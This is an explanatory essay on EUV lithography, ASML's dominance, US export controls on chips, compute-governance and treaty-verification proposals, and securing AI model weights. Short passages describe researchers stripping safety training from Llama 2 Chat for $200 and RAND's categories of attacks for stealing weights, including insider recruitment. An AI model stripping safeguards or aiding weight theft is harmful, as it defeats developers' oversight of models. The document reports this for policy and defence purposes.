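Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. When Kinoshita presented the work in 1986, much of the audience did not believe it. American government laboratories took up the idea a few years later, but in 1996 budget cuts at the Department of Energy threatened to end their programme.

According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, pounded the table in anger at the proposal to fund EUV research but gave way because Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, saw no alternative. In September 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola announced a company, EUV LLC, which would spend $250 million over three years at the Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories. Intel's *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997) calls this the largest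 private investment ever made in a Department of Energy research project.

The companies in the consortium paid all the development costs, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997), and received the rights to the inventions in return. The American government contributed its laboratories, more than 100 researchers and the results of their earlier work. EUV was a risky choice. In 1997, a task force of the American industry body SEMATECH ranked it fourth among the candidates for the next generation of lithography. The work took six years instead of the planned three, according to Gwyn and Wurm's *EUV LLC* (2008).

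The government also influenced who could join. American officials did not want the laboratories' work to strengthen Japanese toolmakers, so Nikon and Canon did not join, although Intel's announcement had named Nikon among the project's supporters. The only established American lithography company in the project, Silicon Valley Group (SVG), had about 5% of the market. Intel pushed to include ASML, which signed a contract in June 1999 (Photonics Online, *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team*, 1999). According to VerWey, ASML promised to build a large American factory, buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and share its own European research. Hacker writes that nobody enforced the promise about components.

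In 2001 ASML bought SVG, a supplier Intel had long relied on, and the purchase ended American production of lithography machines. ASML was now the largest lithography company in the world and the only one with full access to the consortium's work.

### Why Nikon and Canon dropped out

A former head of EUV LLC later wrote that excluding the Japanese companies had prevented a competitive market for EUV machines. But Nikon and Canon kept working on EUV after 1999. Both took part in government-supported Japanese EUV programmes and promised customers machines. Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV. In 2007 Nikon announced that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and a Japanese joint venture.

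Canon and Nikon lost some time because of the exclusion and more because of their own technical choices. Canon worked on X-ray lithography until 2001, and Nikon tried to print with beams of electrons until 2005. ASML had its own electron-beam project with the American company Applied Materials, but closed it in early 2001, soon after joining the consortium.

Nikon also lost ground in ordinary lithography. It tried to replace 193 nm light with 157 nm light, which required lenses made of calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that is hard to polish. Burn Lin of TSMC persuaded ASML to keep the 193 nm light and add water between the lens and the wafer. ASML introduced its first immersion machine in 2003. By the time Nikon abandoned 157 nm light in 2005, ASML had 53% of the market, according to Hacker.

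Immersion lithography let chipmakers keep shrinking their circuits with DUV, so they could wait for EUV much longer than anyone had planned. It also earned ASML the money to keep developing EUV. The wait was especially hard on companies with falling sales and no immersion business as large as ASML's. Canon left EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, when, according to VerWey, development had become too expensive.

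### Customers pay for the last stage

ASML delivered prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006. In 2010 it shipped a pre-production machine to Samsung for about $120 million, compared with the $15–20 million that ASML and Nikon had quoted in 2001. The machine worked but was far too slow for volume production, which needed a source delivering about 250 watts of EUV light. The machine's source delivered one watt, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

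By 2012 ASML was short of money and asked its largest customers to invest. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. The money paid for research and for shares totaling 23% of ASML. The three chipmakers were competitors, but they all needed EUV machines, and by then no other company was trying to sell one.

ASML then bought Cymer, the San Diego company developing the light source, for $2.5 billion. It made the offer in late 2012 and completed the purchase in 2013. The weak first pulse that flattens the droplet helped Cymer's engineers raise the power in stages. ASML and TSMC engineers also redesigned the droplet generator. The new droplets were about half the size but produced as much light, so less tin reached the collector and the machine could run longer between repairs.

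The light source reached 250 watts in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour. Samsung and TSMC began using the machines for volume production, and phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Benschop had predicted volume production for 2006. Hacker cites an estimate that the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014, with no guarantee that it would work.

### Zeiss, Trumpf and the parts a rival cannot order

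ASML buys about 80% of its materials from other companies and has some 5,100 suppliers. The most important parts are not for sale to competitors, so a competitor could not make the same machines just by buying the parts and assembling them.

The semiconductor business of the German company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of optics, including the collector. ASML owns 24.9% of that business and has an exclusive arrangement with it. ASML tells its shareholders that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build, and that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business. Cymer, which ASML owns, supplies the light source, using lasers from another German company, Trumpf. A Trumpf executive has called the two firms "virtually merged", Hacker writes, though neither owns the other.

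Even without these ties, a rival could not use the same parts, because Zeiss makes each mirror for one particular path of light and Trumpf builds the laser around the timing of ASML's droplets. A supplier would have to spend years developing new mirrors or a new laser for a customer that had not yet sold a machine, while risking its business with ASML.

The rival would also have to make the parts work together. An ASML engineer once told the founder of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese competitor, that the company could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints. ASML has an obvious interest in that view, but its own history supports it. In 2010 ASML had the blueprints, the suppliers and a working machine, and it still needed almost nine years to make the machine productive. China has since built an EUV prototype that produces light, but like ASML in 2010, it still has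 to make the machine reliable enough for a fab to use.

ASML can increase production only gradually because suppliers including Zeiss and Trumpf have to expand first, heise online's *Lithography systems* reports. Some essential modules, including the droplet generator, come from the United States, which gives the American government a claim to influence where the machines go.

### The other machines in a fab

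A fab also needs machines that deposit films on the wafer, coat it with resist, develop the resist, etch the films and inspect the result. *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) reports that lithography accounts for only 10–12% of spending on fab equipment for flash memory. The share is higher for advanced logic. Most of the spending on other equipment goes to a small group of American and Japanese companies.

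| Equipment | Main makers | Alternatives for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | None |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | One, with a much smaller share |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron, SCREEN (Japan) | Few, and Tokyo Electron dominates |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (United States); Hitachi, Lasertec (Japan); ASML | Some, but not for every task |
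| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials (United States); Tokyo Electron | Several |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research; Tokyo Electron; ASM International (Netherlands) | Several for most films |

Deposition and etching machines are the easiest to replace, because several large companies compete to sell them. Some specialised methods have fewer suppliers. ASM International, ASML's former parent, is strongest in atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time.

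Coating machines are harder to replace. They connect directly to the lithography machine and have to match its speed, so a fault in either machine stops both. Lam Research offers an alternative for EUV that deposits the resist from a vapour instead of spreading a liquid.

Inspection machines are even harder to replace. KLA's machines find defects that a fab could otherwise discover only when finished chips fail, perhaps months later. Other companies can do parts of this work, such as ASML, which sells machines that search for defects with 25 electron beams at once. But a fab that lost KLA's machines would also lose the records of past defects that engineers use to interpret new ones. Without good inspection, yields improve more slowly even if every other machine works.

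A choice of suppliers is most useful before a fab opens. Each process depends on recipes, which set the gases, pressures, temperatures and times for every machine. If a fab switches to a rival's etching machine, even an equally good one, engineers have to develop a new recipe and prove that it doesn't reduce the yield. This can take months, so fabs rarely change suppliers partway through a process generation.

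As with design software, one government can cut a fab off from several suppliers at once, because Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are all American. A fab that lost all three could still get most of its etching and deposition machines from Tokyo Electron, but it would struggle to replace KLA. If Japan and the Netherlands also cut it off, it would have to depend on much less experienced suppliers.

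Chipmakers that use EUV machines also depend on other suppliers. VerWey lists only two makers of EUV mask blanks, AGC and Hoya, both Japanese, and seven suppliers of resist. Three of the seven are Japanese, and one of these, JSR, owns another of the seven, the American company Inpria. The machines that draw the patterns on the masks come from IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and from NuFlare and JEOL in Japan.

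### Service and spare parts

A fab still depends on its equipment makers after buying their machines. ASML has engineers on call day and night near its customers' fabs. One of them, Edison Alameda in Chandler, Arizona, starts work by reading a report on the previous 12 hours' faults. The local teams solve about 95% of problems themselves and can ask ASML's regional support network for help with the rest. Software can predict some failures, but ASML says that complex machines such as EUV systems still depend heavily on human experts.

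Spare parts matter as much as engineers. Tin gradually dirties the collector of an EUV machine until the fab has to replace it, and only Zeiss makes replacements. In etching machines, the reactive gases that cut the wafer also wear away parts of the chamber. Owners also rely on the manufacturer for upgrades, some of which let a machine process more wafers an hour.

About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, some by their second or third owners. Owners of older machines depend less on ASML, since they can do more of the maintenance themselves or hire other companies to do it. Even so, ASML has had to redesign electronics for a model from the early 1990s because the original components were no longer available.

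A fab that cannot buy new machines keeps its existing capacity, but if it also loses service, that capacity shrinks as machines break down. How quickly it shrinks depends on the fab's stock of parts and the skill of its own engineers. The most advanced machines are likely to be affected first. The United States already exploits this dependence on service by limiting the support that Americans may give to advanced fabs in China, even for equipment made outside the United States.

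## Governments turn concentrated supply into export controls, 2018 to 2024

In 2018 SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, ordered an EUV machine from ASML, which needed a Dutch licence to deliver it. EUV machines are on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of civilian goods with military uses, which 42 countries maintain. European Union law requires a licence to export goods on the list, and each member state decides on its own applications. The Dutch government issued a licence in 2018 but let it expire in mid-2019, after American officials had lobbied against the sale. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

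The United States lobbied the Dutch government because it could not block the sale itself. American export rules covered a foreign product bound for China if controlled American content made up more than 25% of its value, and the EUV machine fell below that share. The Dutch decision was enough to block the sale because SMIC had no other supplier.

### Huawei and the foreign direct product rule

In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything that falls under American export rules. But Huawei designed its own processors and TSMC made them in Taiwan, with too little American content for the rules to apply. TSMC could therefore keep selling them to Huawei, which led American officials to a legal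 tool that does not depend on the share of American parts.

The foreign direct product rule covers goods according to how they were made. A product made abroad falls under American rules if it results directly from certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment does. The rule was decades old but narrow, applying to sensitive goods bound for particular countries. In May 2020 BIS extended it to goods for a particular customer. According to the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), it now covered:

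- chip designs that Huawei produced with American technology or software, including design software (EDA);
- chips that a foreign foundry made to Huawei's designs, if essential equipment in the foundry was itself a product of American technology.

A Huawei phone processor met both conditions. Its designers used American software, and TSMC etched and inspected the wafers with machines from companies such as Lam Research and KLA. BIS counts equipment as essential if it plays a part in any stage of production, including testing, so a single American inspection machine would be enough. TSMC therefore needed an American licence to ship a chip made in Taiwan to Huawei. Moving the order to Samsung would not have helped Huawei, because Samsung's fabs use the same equipment.

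TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, which had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019. Wafers already in production could ship until September 14, 2020. If TSMC had defied the rule, it would have risked losing the American machines, software and service it needed for all its other customers.

Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. In August 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to chips designed by any company if Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) also brought the number of listed affiliates to 152. BIS would normally refuse licences, but it would consider chips for equipment below the 5G standard case by case. It rejected an industry association's request to exempt some older products, made at nodes such as 28 nm and 130 nm, because it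 wanted to review every transaction.

### From one company to a whole country

On October 7, 2022, BIS applied similar methods to China as a whole. Its earlier controls on military uses generally required an exporter to know that a product would serve a forbidden purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argues that China's policy of merging civilian and military research had made this hard to tell. The new rules therefore required licences for:

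- accelerators above a performance threshold, and computers containing them, including foreign-made ones that the foreign direct product rule could reach;
- many goods for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance in 41,600 cubic feet or less;
- certain advanced chipmaking equipment, and any item under American rules going to a Chinese fab that made logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers;
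- help from "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, to such fabs, even if the goods involved were entirely foreign.

BIS would refuse most applications, but it would judge those for Chinese factories owned by American or allied companies case by case. In response to the control on people, ASML told its American employees within days to stop serving customers in China.

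For accelerators, BIS needed a measure of computing power that designers could not evade by changing the precision of the arithmetic. It multiplied speed by the number of bits in each operation. BIS now calls the result total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume the chip can skip zeros, but TPP ignores that gain. Nvidia's H100, its leading accelerator of 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

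1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the H100 performs half as many operations as at 8 bits, so multiplying operations by bit length gives almost the same score. That score was more than three times the threshold of 4,800. The H100's predecessor, the A100, scored 4,992, just above the threshold.

Under a second condition, the 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This made some sense, because training depends on fast links, but it gave Nvidia a simple way to keep selling. Nvidia reduced the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the chip in China as the A800. It also cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 and called the result the H800. Both kept the full TPP of the originals.

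Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The 2022 rules also left a gap in equipment controls. Tokyo Electron could supply Chinese fabs that Applied Materials and Lam Research had lost as customers, and ASML could still sell those fabs DUV immersion machines. SMIC was already using such machines to make 7 nm chips with repeated exposures. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to align their controls but did not publish the agreement.

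Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment on July 23, 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and inspection. The Dutch controls followed on September 1 and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards, and some deposition equipment. Each government acted under its own law, and neither named China. The controls' effect on Chinese buyers therefore depended on which licences officials refused.

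The Dutch government chose which machines to control based on overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places one pattern on top of another. Repeated exposures depend on accurate overlay, but a fab could still do much with the slightly less accurate NXT:1980i, which remained free of Dutch controls. Customers also had months of warning, and China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 46% in the third quarter of 2023, much higher than in earlier years.

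In October 2023 BIS extended its own control to NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines bound for advanced Chinese fabs. For these sales it cut the minimum American content from 25% to zero, so any controlled American part brought a machine under the rule. Four years earlier, the American government had been unable to control an EUV machine because its share of American content was too low.

### New thresholds and the memory rule

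BIS also dropped the condition on links in October 2023. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS also wanted to prevent buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power. It added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

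A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density was at least 5.92. If a designer cut the A100, which covers 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, well under 4,800, but the rule would still cover it because its density would be about 6.0. Cutting the A100 into four would avoid the rule, but users would have to connect four times as many chips. BIS also created a lower band, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify BIS before sending chips in this band to China.

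| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the new limits, and it fell just below both thresholds of the lower band. It had only 15% of the H100's computing power but more memory bandwidth (4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.35), which TPP does not measure. This made it poor for training but good for inference, where an accelerator often spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic.

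The October 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement for accelerators to more than 40 other countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to obtain the chips through intermediaries. However, Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls neither let officials check where a chip is after it is sold nor stop a restricted company from renting the same computing power from a cloud provider abroad.

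On December 2, 2024, BIS extended its export controls to memory, requiring licences for HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. All HBM then in production exceeded that level. An HBM3 stack, for example, delivers 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The foreign direct product rule applied the requirement to SK Hynix and Samsung as well, which left Chinese accelerator designers without a legal source of advanced HBM and made memory a larger constraint on them. HBM already packaged with an exportable accelerator remained legal, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

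The same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. A new foreign direct product rule extended the controls to equipment made abroad, but BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. The exemption let BIS restrict equipment makers elsewhere without overriding Japan and the Netherlands, the two allies whose cooperation it needed most.

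### Why computing power looked governable

These controls had a narrow aim, which was to slow China's military and technological progress. Some researchers saw in them a method for governing AI more generally. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest account of the idea. The 19 co-authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, argued that computing power is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI because of four properties:

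- It is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical object, whereas an algorithm spreads once someone publishes it.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their performance.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, so governments have only a few companies to regulate.

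The paper's ratings show how far computing power differs from the other inputs, and from the trained model that results:

| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

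Export controls use these properties mainly to deny chips to a rival. Sastry and colleagues considered wider uses. Cloud companies could report very large training runs so that governments would know who was building the most capable models. Governments could give researchers working on beneficial uses more computing power, or require several parties to approve a risky training run.

Sastry and colleagues preferred to act before training because a finished model is easy to copy, and thieves could use it without a regulator's approval. Large training runs also involve few companies. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in an American executive order of 2023, would cost at least $100 million. That looks low, because their own assumptions of $5.60 an hour for an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed give a cost of about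 $520 million.

The A800 and H20 complicate the claim that computing power is quantifiable. Officials measured the chips correctly both times, but Nvidia could reduce whatever they measured and keep much of what customers wanted. An export rule has to measure the right property of a chip as well as measure it accurately, and the right property differs between training and inference.

Some dangerous models may also need little computing power. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. They also describe how researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model with public weights, using one GPU and $200. They conclude that limits on computing power suit the largest general models and that smaller ones need other regulation.

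### Using the supply chain to verify a treaty

If a few factories make all the advanced chips, inspectors could in principle track every chip from the factory to a data centre. This interests researchers who want governments to be able to stop AI development by agreement. Many of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which holds that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction.

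*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A government might hide a data centre, or it might replace a large one with many small ones by splitting a training run between them (distributed training). Chips, however, have to come from one of a few known plants. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls would help a treaty, because concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must take part.

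*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. By the paper's estimates, training DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took four to five times as much computing power as the ban would allow.

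The limit of 16 chips helps enforce the limit on training. If each H100 sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. To finish sooner, a secret project would need more chips than it could legally hold in one place.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what governments would have to do now to keep this option open, even if they never use it. One recommendation is to keep the chip supply chain concentrated by allowing chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections, which Barnett considers easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. The focus is again on training because it may take 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators to train a dangerous model but only a few to run it, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

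Better algorithms could undermine the whole scheme because they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years of progress at the low rate, the 16 chips could do in 80 days what had previously taken them two years. At the high rate, they would need about five hours. The proposed treaty would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, with interviews of researchers and protection for whistleblowers. These restrictions would be much harder to verify than the number of chips.

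Sastry and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that better algorithms help everyone, so whoever has the most computing power should still build the most capable model. This is a good argument for export controls, which aim to keep a country ahead of a rival. It does not work for a treaty meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, because a model above that level is dangerous even if a better one exists.

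Verification also needs technology that does not exist yet. Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and found that those most important for a treaty were the least developed. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but researchers have tested it only where nobody was trying to fool it. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, they would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. Inspectors in data centres could do much of the verification sooner, as Scher and Thiergart stress, but only if rival governments let them in.

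Even a scheme that worked would give great power to the states that ran it. The draft treaty puts the United States and China in charge of an executive council, which could expand to include others. Both governments would learn where the world's large computing sites were and could help decide who received chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use such powers to suppress dissent, and that companies could capture the regulators to keep out competitors. They suggest leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls regularly. Scher and colleagues accept some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present course carries more risk, largely because they believe it may lead to extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has much less reason to accept the risk of abuse.

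Critics can cite the Huawei case as a precedent. BIS wrote a rule for one company in 2020 and applied the same method to all of China two years later. Other countries had no vote, even though their companies had to comply. Keeping the supply chain concentrated would also prolong the world's dependence on Taiwan, which governments are spending heavily to reduce.

Export controls may themselves end the concentration of supply. Barnett wants controls on equipment because they make a second supply chain harder to build. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying China chips gives it a stronger reason to build one without American involvement. Both effects are real, but they work on different timescales. A fab that cannot buy a machine loses production at once, while a domestic replacement may take a decade. Once China has its own machines, however, neither an American licence nor a treaty that relies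 on a few foreign suppliers can control the chips they make.

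## Model weights become something to guard, 2019 to 2024

Export controls can block shipments of chips, but they do not protect the model weights trained on them. AI developers began to argue publicly about guarding weights in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and declined to publish it in full. Until then, researchers had commonly released trained models with their papers so others could check the results and build on them.

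### GPT-2 and release in stages

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue almost any text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It then released larger versions one at a time, an approach Solaiman (2019) calls "staged release" in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Between stages, OpenAI and its partners studied the risks and benefits of the versions already in use.

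By August 2019 they had found no malicious use, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, also replicated it that month. In November OpenAI released the full weights, partly to help researchers detect text that GPT-2 had written. By then, other developers had published larger models.

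Under staged release, OpenAI could cancel the next version of GPT-2 at any point but could not withdraw the versions it had already released. At two bytes per parameter, even the full model takes up only 3 gigabytes, which a home internet connection can download in minutes. Secrecy also protected GPT-2 only until someone else trained an equivalent. It is unclear whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm, because the absence of misuse could mean either that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

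### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta approved researchers case by case to download the weights, CyberScoop reported. On March 3, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the weights on the internet forum 4chan. It was the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

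The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that a developer also has little ability to monitor people who run a model on their own computers.

In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta that criminals would now always have access to LLaMA. They accepted that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses, but argued that a company can update a model more effectively by keeping control of it.

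Their letter mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built on LLaMA. The researchers took it offline after it gave false and troubling answers, which they could do because they controlled the public service. They also withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, another DeepLearning.AI article. The researchers respected Meta's conditions, but those conditions did not restrain the people who had downloaded the leaked file.

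The leak showed little, however, about how easily someone could steal weights from a developer determined to protect them. Sella Nevo, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, said in an interview for Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024) that Meta had given LLaMA to almost anyone who asked and had planned to publish it anyway. Early in 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way when an employee of one of its customers uploaded it. Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader credit the company. Mistral had also already given the weights to many outsiders, so its leak was also a poor test of security.

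### Developers start guarding the file

By the end of 2023, some developers treated their weights as their most important secret. Jason Clinton, security chief at the AI company Anthropic, told VentureBeat that protecting "that one file" took almost half of Clinton's working time. OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how they protected them.

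Some people in the industry thought this was pointless. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late", because capable weights were already free to download and many people knew how to train more. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued there was little evidence that open models added much risk beyond what closed models and older technology already posed. Clinton agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the biggest risks, but worried about later, more capable ones. Meanwhile, Meta had published the weights of LLaMA's successor on purpose.

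### Why RAND singled out weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), published in May 2024 with Nevo as lead author, was the most detailed public study of the problem at the time. It concentrates on weights because the file is valuable to a thief and practical to protect.

A model's weights combine the results of all the computing, data and research that went into it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights could therefore generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what it cost to train GPT-4. The thief would also escape the developer's monitoring and could train away the model's safety restrictions.

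Weights are also easier to protect than the other ingredients. An engineer can remember a model's design, and many employees need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights fill terabytes, and most people who work with them do not need to read the whole file.

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

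- running unauthorised code;
- compromising existing credentials;
- undermining the access control system;
- bypassing the main security system altogether;
- attacks specific to AI;
- unusual forms of access to data or networks;
- unauthorised physical access;
- attacks through suppliers;
- human intelligence, such as recruiting an employee.

RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence of real use, if several experts said they knew of unpublished cases, or if most experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge. Strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker needs only one route that works.

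### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND divides attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each security level (SL) should stop the corresponding class and includes the defences of the levels below it. The table shows some of the 167 measures. The word "years" marks those that RAND thought could take years, perhaps five, to develop and install.

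| Level | Attackers it should stop | Limits of one operation | Main defences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Encrypted weights, restricted access, access logs, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
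| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Few central copies, access only through restricted software, approval by several people, insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage, confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data (years) |
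| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated networks (years), special hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights (years), security equal to that for top-secret material |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice for any technology company. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND puts insiders in the next class of attackers, alongside criminal gangs, because defending against either costs about the same.

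The main change at SL3 is that far fewer people can read the weights directly. Nevo illustrated the reason with a calculation. If 50 employees can copy the file and each is 98% certain not to leak it, the chance that none of them does is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

That leaves a 64% chance of a leak, which falls to 18% with ten employees. The 98% chance that any one employee will not leak is a guess, and probably too low for ordinary staff. Nevo said that hundreds of people had access even at the most careful laboratories, and the formula gives a 98% chance of a leak with 200 people. Either employees were more trustworthy than the formula assumes or some thefts went unnoticed. Still, the risk rises with each person who has access. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

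Researchers can often do their work without reading the weights directly. They can send approved requests to a server that holds the weights, or run their own code there while the server limits how much data comes back. Nevo suggested a limit of 100 bits a second, which is about as much as a person can take in. At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take about 2,500 years. A public service cannot work with such a limit. Nevo estimated that ChatGPT sent its users at least 100 billion bits a day, a rate at which a terabyte would take only 80 days. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether the benefits of limiting outgoing data outweighed the drawbacks.

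SL4 relies on hardware because RAND assumes that a state knows of software flaws that nobody else has found. The most popular SL4 measure was confidential computing. Developers already encrypted weights in storage and in transit but had to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip, which holds the key and runs only approved code. The experts overwhelmingly supported it, but in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use. Nevo warned that it would not stop sophisticated physical attacks or attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers.

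Higher levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. These figures assume the layers fail independently, but one corrupt administrator might defeat several at once.

RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It described SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

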